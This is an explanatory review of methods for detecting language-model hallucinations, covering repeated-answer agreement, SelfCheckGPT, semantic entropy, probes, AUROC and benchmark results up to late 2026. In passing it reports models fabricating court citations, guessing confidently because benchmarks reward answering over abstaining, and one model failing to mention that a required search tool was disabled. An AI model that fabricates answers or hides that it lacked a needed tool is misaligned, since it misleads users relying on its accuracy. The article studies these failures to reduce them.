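# Detecting hallucinations in language models: what sampling, probes and interpretability add to scale

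## What hallucination detectors do and how they are scored

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or unsupported. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, describe an invented court ruling in the same assured prose as a real one. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. One reason, according to Damien Charlotin, who compiles those decisions, is that legal citations all follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template without a real case (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026). A lawyer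 has to look up the case to find out whether it exists.

A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be false. Many detectors get that score from the model itself, by comparing several of its answers to one question or by reading the numbers it computes while it writes. A detector is a faster first filter than looking up every claim. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that a single sentence can contain tens of separate claims, each of which needs several searches. Larger and better-trained models also make fewer false statements without a detector, so it is unclear how much a detector still adds.

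### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a date made of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.2. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

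Models learn these probabilities mainly by predicting the next token in huge amounts of text whose statements nobody has labelled as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this lack of labels to explain why large models rarely misspell words but get obscure facts wrong. Spelling errors disappear with more training because spelling follows patterns. A model can always produce a well-formed date for a pet's birthday, but birthdays follow no pattern from which it could work out the right one.

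A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer updates the list, and the model turns the final version into probabilities for the next token. The numbers each layer produces are called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta used in many detector studies, has 80 layers, and *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) read 8,192 numbers per token from each layer it examined. An answer of 100 tokens therefore involves about 65 million activations, which the user doesn't see.

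### Kinds of hallucination

Two false answers can look alike but have different causes, so a detector that catches one may miss the other.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C (correct) and sometimes KRAS G12D (incorrect) under identical instructions. Similarly, when OpenAI asked a popular chatbot for the title of a dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher, the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

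Other errors are consistent, meaning that the model gives the same false answer repeatedly, perhaps because a common misconception appeared often in its training text. Asking the model again does not reveal such an error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if the model's answer at temperature zero and 15 more answers sampled at a higher temperature all have the same meaning.

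A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said the regulator approved it in 2019. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that even a true statement counts as a hallucination in this setting if the supplied text does not support it. A detector that looks only for factual errors would correctly pass such a statement, but would be scored as missing a hallucination.

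Whether an error looks arbitrary or consistent also depends on how one asks the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to two fairly small models, then repeated each question with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. About 62% of the wrong answers became correct under at least one variation, and 36% never did. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that never changed to a correct answer or an expression of doubt fell to 4%. So when the prompt permits it, these models at least sometimes express doubt on many questions where they had seemed to hold a fixed false belief.

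In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then found ordinary prompts under which the same model answered them wrongly with high certainty. A lack of knowledge cannot explain these errors, and a detector that flags low-confidence answers would miss them.

Papers on hallucination detection define their terms differently. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for an arbitrary error that changes when one asks again, while Kim and colleagues use it for nearly the reverse, an error that no rewording corrects. The older meaning, from Farquhar and colleagues, is more useful for detectors that compare repeated answers. "Hallucination" is also used inconsistently. Kim and colleagues audited papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The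 rest did not clearly separate it from abstention (declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know") or from hedged answers. Without that separation, a detector can get credit for flagging "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912", even though the reader can already see the doubt in the answer.

### From a score to a decision

A detector outputs a score. Whoever deploys it must choose a threshold above which an answer counts as suspect, and whether the system then shows a warning, abstains, or looks the answer up in an outside source. Obeso and colleagues built a version that stops the model mid-answer when any token's score passes the threshold and replaces the answer with "I don't know". Without this intervention, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised accuracy on the questions it attempted, but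 a meaningful cut in hallucinations also removed roughly half of the correct answers.

The best threshold depends on what follows a flag. Flagging half of the correct answers is a serious drawback if the model then withholds them, but might be a minor one if they only get a second look. Where a clinician reviews each flagged answer, *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) favours high recall, the share of false answers that the detector catches, on the grounds that an unnecessary review is better than a missed error.

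Researchers usually want to compare detectors before choosing a threshold, so they use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a detector scores a random false answer above a random true one. Suppose a detector gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

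AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold or the share of answers that are false. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose it for this reason to compare detectors across test sets with very different error rates. However, a working system runs at one threshold, and a detector with a higher AUROC than another can still do worse at that threshold. The usual remedy is to report recall at a fixed false positive rate, which is the share of false answers caught when a set share of true answers, often 10%, is wrongly flagged. The two measures can rank detectors differently. Obeso and colleagues tested two probes, small classifiers that predict from activations whether an answer is false, on Llama-3.3-70B with mathematics problems. The probe with the higher AUROC (0.875 against 0.864) had the lower recall at a 10% false positive rate (65% against 69%).

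On long texts, their best probes reached about 70% recall at a 10% false-positive rate. If 300 of 1,000 answers are false, such a detector catches 210 of the false answers and wrongly flags 70 of the 700 true ones.

| | False answers | True answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 70 | 280 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 630 | 720 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

If the system withholds everything it flags, 720 answers remain, and 90 of them are false. The error rate among the answers a reader sees falls from 30% to 12.5%, whereas withholding 280 answers at random would leave it at 30%. Relying on the remaining answers is still far from safe, because one in eight is false and people may check answers less when they aren't flagged. Three in four flags are correct here only because false answers are so common. If 50 of the 1,000 answers were false instead of 300, the same detector would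 have the same AUROC, but it would flag 35 false answers and 95 true ones, so most of its flags would be wrong.

### What it means to add to scale

A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 should be compared with two signals that are available without a detector, rather than with guessing. The first is output confidence, a score computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated, and computing it needs no extra run of the model. The second is stated confidence, which the model gives in words or as a number when asked how sure it is.

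*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers, so their scores can be compared directly. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, a simple form of output confidence had 0.76, and a probe had 0.81. The probe beat guessing (0.50) by 0.31, but it beat output confidence by only 0.05. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, the same probe again had 0.81 but output confidence had only 0.67, a difference of 0.14. The size of the gain depends as much on how informative the model's own probabilities are as on the detector.

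Output confidence is often hard to beat. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures of uncertainty on three older open models and found that the plain probability of the answer was a strong baseline that took little compute. Two of the more elaborate measures at the top of their ranking ordered the answers in much the same way, so part of the extra computation reproduces a signal that was already available. Answer length alone, an even cruder baseline, gave an AUROC of 0.75 when Llama-2-13B answered from supplied documents, higher than any uncertainty measure they tried.

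A detector should also be compared with a better model. In the example of 1,000 answers, a model that got only 125 wrong would match the detector's 12.5% error rate while giving 875 true answers instead of 630. Better training can also make a model abstain without a detector. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. Errors fell by 49 percentage points and correct answers by two. A detector for the older model would have to offer a better tradeoff between errors removed and correct answers lost, or else still remove errors when applied to the newer model.

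### What a detector needs to see

Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. Some need only its text output. They ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Others, such as output confidence, need the probabilities of the words. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, has versions for both kinds of access. Probes and methods that look for the internal mechanism behind an error need the model's activations. Li and colleagues call the three levels black-box, gray-box and white-box.

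A model's owner can use all three, and so can anyone with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Customers of the large closed models see much less. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI does not return word probabilities for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never returned any, and Google gives only the 20 most likely options for each token. Google may be withdrawing even those. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reports getting no probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hospital or law firm that rents a model without these probabilities cannot compute the cheapest baseline, and has to rely on stated confidence or pay for repeated answers.

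Access to a model's probabilities or activations raises the best performance a detector can reach, but doesn't guarantee a better detector. On Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues found that text-only detectors, those using probabilities and those using activations all had an average AUROC of about 0.66. Individual activation-based methods ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

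## The view that larger and better-trained models make detectors unnecessary

A detector is worth running only if the model still gives false answers. One view is that the need for detectors is temporary, because developers keep building more knowledgeable models and can train them to say "I don't know" when they lack an answer. On this view, effort spent on a separate detector would be better spent on the model itself. The view has considerable support, since large models can estimate fairly well whether their answers are right, and the best models' error rates fell substantially between 2025 and late 2026.

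### Larger models judge their own answers better

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether a model can evaluate its own answers. They had a model answer a question, then gave both the question and the answer back to the same model and asked whether the answer was true or false. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True".

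They also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them are right. Calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size. Models were worse at grading answers they had written themselves, since they tended to rate their own answers as plausible, but most measures of this ability also improved with size. Models graded an answer better when they were first shown many of their other answers to the same question.

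Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection, though. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer, on a test where it gets 60% right, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt improved calibration more than AUROC. They also found that replacing one multiple-choice option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration.

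Further training does not always help. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it had only been trained to predict text. According to OpenAI, models can lose this calibration during reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

### Why models guess

A model that can estimate its chance of being right could decline to answer when that chance is low. In the research paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, Adam Tauman Kalai and three co-authors explain why models so often guess instead, starting with how models learn from text.

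Suppose a model wrote only true statements. One could then use it to sort true statements from false ones, by accepting any statement to which it gave a high enough probability. Writing true statements is therefore at least as hard as sorting them. For a test that mixes true and false statements half and half, Kalai and his co-authors prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

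A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the term in brackets is tiny. Miscalibration is also usually small in a model that has just learned to predict text. That leaves the sorting error, which is large for any fact that follows no pattern and does not appear in the training text.

For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning draws on a method of Alan Turing's that uses the share of items seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen.

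This result holds for a model of any size, so adding parameters without adding data would not remove such errors. But the result doesn't limit what later training can do. An example from the paper is a simple database that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and his co-authors argue that later training hasn't solved the problem because of the tests developers use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by answering than by abstaining. A model that guesses at 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about 10 right and outscore a model that declines to answer, despite making about 3,640 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for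 abstaining. Developers choose their data, methods and models partly by such scores, which favours models that guess.

They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. They want mainstream tests, including coding tests, to adopt this rule, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

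*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how much the scoring matters. On ordinary scoring, GPT-5-mini looked slightly less accurate than o4-mini, which almost never abstains. GPT-5-mini was more accurate once the instructions stated how errors would count. Some developers already report a score that penalises errors. For example, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document on testing and safety that Anthropic published with the model, includes a "net score" that adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer.

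### How often current models are wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the prompts. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, which summarises OpenAI's system card, reports that only 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect on prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations. About 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 7.3% for the older GPT-5 Thinking, so newer versions don't always make fewer major errors.

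Short factual questions are also close to solved for models that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA for GPT-5 Thinking with search. The test's own error rate is about 3%, so there is little room left to improve.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error. The gains were largest at the settings with the least reasoning. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to produce errors, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not show how often ordinary users encounter errors. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy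 complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because the older tests had become too easy for models. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then extracts claims from the answers, searches the web, opens the cited sources (including PDFs) and checks whether each source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For code, the judge instead flags any response that installs, imports or calls something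 that doesn't exist.

To limit the cost, they scored 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and all 200 in coding. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
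| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

The average hallucination rate fell by more than half between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, which supports the case for scale. But the best configuration still failed on about 30% of what the judge checked, in fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

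These rates overstate how often the models said something false, because they also count true claims with bad citations. The judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim also matched those of human annotators only 87.9% of the time, while two humans agreed 92.5% of the time. Neither problem is large enough to explain rates of 30% to 85%. A more serious limitation is that all the models tested are older than the best models of autumn 2026.

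### Wrong answers and declined answers

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's headline "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. A rate of 80% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to 80% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not that 80% of all its answers were wrong.

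The first results appeared in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer wrongly than correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, but *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Anthropic's best, got only 16% right but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%.

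By November 2026 the leaders looked very different. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so these published figures are enough to estimate how many of every 100 questions each model got right, got wrong or left unanswered.

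| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate as defined by Artificial Analysis | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 70% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

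(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The last column is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. By that measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 was no safer than GPT-5, despite its far lower hallucination rate. It declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, but it could answer so few that more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has broad knowledge and often declines to answer, and only about one in 14 of its answers was wrong. This result is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that detectors are becoming unnecessary. The improvement since 2025 is, if anything, larger than it looks, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the newer version of the test.

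The share of wrong answers fell quickly between two of Google's models. Gemini 3 Pro led the original ranking with a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. That works out to about 53% of questions right and 40% wrong, so it rarely abstained. Gemini 4 Carbon, tested on a harder set, got only slightly more questions right but answered only about 5% wrong.

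### What size, reasoning, search and abstention each contribute

"Scale" covers several changes that developers often make at the same time, and they affect errors in different ways.

Size mostly adds knowledge. In HalluHard, the average hallucination rate fell from 85.1% to 75.9% to 71.8% across the three sizes of GPT-5, and from 79.5% to 65.6% to 60.0% across Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5. But size does not determine what a model does when it lacks the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon are both among the strongest models available, yet Fable gives more than four times as many wrong answers. In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined almost all the others. OpenAI notes that a small model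 with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helps with errors that careful work can fix. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because models process words as tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went through the word letter by letter and found one. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that the model never saw, but the extra steps might help it detect that it lacks the answer. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, early reasoning models declined to answer more often than ordinary ones.

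The overall effect of reasoning is uneven. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model was one point worse on average than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues suggest that models which reason more write longer and more detailed answers, which leaves more room for error. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* describes a similar finding from 2025, when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made more claims than the models it was compared with, and so more correct claims and more false ones. On the hardest part of *HalluWorld* (2026), a test built on artificial worlds whose true state is known, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate only from 19.5% to 17.8%,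 while the older o3 had the lowest rate, at 15.5%.

Web search gives the model facts it never learned. It halved the average HalluHard rate of Claude Opus 4.5, and it worked especially well against invented sources. On research questions, the share of claims citing a source that didn't exist or was wrong fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, while the share of claims that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%, perhaps because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. In law, search did not help GPT-5.2 Thinking. A real citation attached to a claim it doesn't support may be worse for the reader than an invented one, because a reader who finds the source may stop checking. Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives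 no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

Training a model to abstain is the most direct way to reduce hallucinations, and it accounts for the largest gaps in error rate between models with similar knowledge. For example, almost all of the drop in errors from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini came from abstention. The behavior extends beyond factual questions. When OpenAI gave its models a task that needed web search but disabled the search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as GPT-6 Astra to leave the problem unmentioned.

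Abstention works less well when a model has only a little information about a subject. Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and research papers they had made up, and some about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models often declined the questions about invented works but tended to answer wrongly about the obscure ones, possibly because the training text contained just enough about them to prompt a guess. GPT-5.2 Thinking abstained on the obscure items significantly more often than GPT-5.2 did without reasoning, so the weakness can be reduced. Still, a detector has the most to add on these questions, because the model's decision about whether to answer is least reliable there.

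### What a simple check still adds

If training and instructions were enough, adding a detector would not help a model that had already been told the penalty for an error. An experiment by Kalai and colleagues comes close to testing this. They put the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models of 2025, first without saying how they would score the answers. They then added a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. The error rates below follow from the scores they published.

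| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. Kalai and colleagues' main conclusion from the experiment is that a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check.

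They then told the models that abstaining would earn half a point, which is equivalent to subtracting one point for an error. This instruction alone raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for always abstaining. Adding the check raised it to 0.30. The other three models, also told the scoring, gained between 0.03 and 0.09 from the check. When told that an error would lose three or nine points, all four models still answered too often without the check and scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

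Gemini 4 Carbon answers only about 5% of the AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly, so even a perfect detector could remove at most that 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but abstains less often, and a perfect detector could remove wrong answers on 22% of the questions.

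## The view that disagreement between repeated answers reveals guessing

The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried is a small version of a common way to detect hallucinations, which is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer every time, while one that is guessing should give different answers. If a president's birthday appears in thousands of training documents, the model puts nearly all its probability on the right date, and ten runs all give that date. For an obscure chemist, it spreads its probability over many plausible dates, and ten runs produce several of them. Someone can see this disagreement without knowing the chemist's birthday.

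This approach needs no reference source or labelled examples of true and false answers. Its simplest form also needs no word probabilities, so it works on models whose API returns only text.

### Majority voting and agreement

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, first used repeated answers to improve a model's reasoning. They sampled 40 step-by-step solutions to each problem, ignored the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer. One problem asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B generated only its most likely solution, it did not subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes. Voting helps when mistaken solutions are spread over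 different answers, so that the correct answer gets the most votes.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting among repeated answers raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Across six sets of maths problems, it added 3 to 7 percentage points for a model with 20 billion parameters and 9 to 24 points for one with 137 billion.

The detector is the share of solutions that agree on the most common answer, not the majority vote itself, which returns an answer however divided the solutions are. If 38 of 40 solutions agree on one problem and only 9 of 40 agree on another, voting returns the most common answer for both, but a detector based on agreement would flag the second. Wang and colleagues found that the share of agreeing solutions was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using it to estimate the model's uncertainty.

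Weighting each vote by the probability the model had given to that solution made almost no difference (74.1% accuracy with weighting, 74.4% without), because the model gave similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. On these problems, agreement between answers was therefore a better sign of correctness than the model's output probabilities.

Both uses require final answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two paragraphs about the same scientist will almost never match word for word, even if all their facts agree.

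### Comparing whole passages

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to longer text. The model writes a passage at temperature zero, then writes 20 more from the same prompt at a higher temperature. SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of the first passage by how well the other 20 support it.

The researchers tried five ways of measuring support. The method that needs the least compute counts how often each word appears across the passages and scores a sentence by its rarest word. Another uses a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text implies or contradicts another. The most accurate method uses a language model to judge whether each sampled passage supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the average of these answers, with "yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If the model answers "no" for 15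 of the 20 passages and "yes" for the other five, the sentence scores 0.75.

SelfCheckGPT tested its method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Human annotators labelled 27% of the 1,908 sentences as accurate, 33% as containing some false information, and 40% as entirely hallucinated.

The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve instead of AUROC. That area is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold loosens, so a detector that guesses at random would score about the same as the share of sentences that are false. The middle column below shows a harder test, in which the detector must find the entirely hallucinated sentences in passages that also contain something true. The last column gives the correlation between the detector's scores and human scores for whole passages.

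| Method | All false sentences | Harder test | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's average word probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word across the samples | 85.6 | 41.0 | 0.65 |
| Small inference model | 92.5 | 45.2 | 0.74 |
| Language model asked about support | 93.4 | 53.2 | 0.78 |
| The same, with the real Wikipedia paragraph instead of samples | 93.6 | 65.3 | 0.86 |

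Even counting rare words did better than GPT-3's own probabilities. In the first column, comparing a sentence with the model's other passages worked almost as well as comparing it with the real article. That test is easy, though, because almost three in four sentences were false. On the harder test, comparing with the real article worked clearly better, probably in part because some false statements recurred in the samples.

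The method doesn't always need 20 samples, since using four lowered the correlation for passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. The best version still requires many separate judgements, 160 for an eight-sentence passage with 20 samples. Manakul and colleagues also point out that one sentence can mix true and false claims, which a single score per sentence cannot separate.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

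"Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to the question "What is the capital of France?", but a program that compares wordings would count them as a disagreement. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) solved this problem by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. They called this measure semantic entropy. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a set of possibilities. It is zero when one possibility has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely.

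Farquhar and colleagues later refined the method and tested it more widely. Their version has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in their main experiments), at a temperature high enough for the answers to differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Compare each new answer with one member of each existing group. If each of the two answers entails the other, meaning that if either is true the other must be too, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
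3. Compute H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups.

Entailment has to hold in both directions because a vague answer can follow from a precise one. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the second doesn't entail the first. The comparison must also include the question, since a one-word answer like "Paris" entails nothing by itself.

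A separate language model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which judged correctly in 93% to 96% of the cases they checked by hand. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers.

To compute p, the standard version adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group, adjusts for length, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The discrete version sets p to the share of the answers in the group, so it needs only the text. The two performed about equally well.

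Suppose someone asks a model when a novel came out. Six of its ten answers mean 1912, three mean 1921 and one means 1909. The discrete version gives

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. If the ten answers were all worded differently and a program counted each separately, every p would be 0.1 and the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. This would happen even if all ten gave the same year. Grouping by meaning removes this false alarm. However, if the novel came out in 1912 and all ten answers give 1921, there is one group with p = 1 and the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for ten correct answers.

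(The 2023 version used a different estimate, which averages −log p over the groups and so gives a rare group as much weight as a common one. Applied to the same shares, it gives 1.34 instead of 0.90, so the two versions' scores are not interchangeable.)

In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments with OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the model's repeated answers varied more when it was wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its ten answers to a question had an average of 3.9 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. When the model answered from a supplied passage, the difference was smaller (1.8 meanings against 1.3), and the AUROC of semantic entropy fell to 0.77.

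Temperature also mattered. At low temperatures, the answers hardly differed even when the model was uncertain, while at high temperatures the model made more mistakes on questions it could otherwise answer. A temperature of 0.5 worked best on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such choices.

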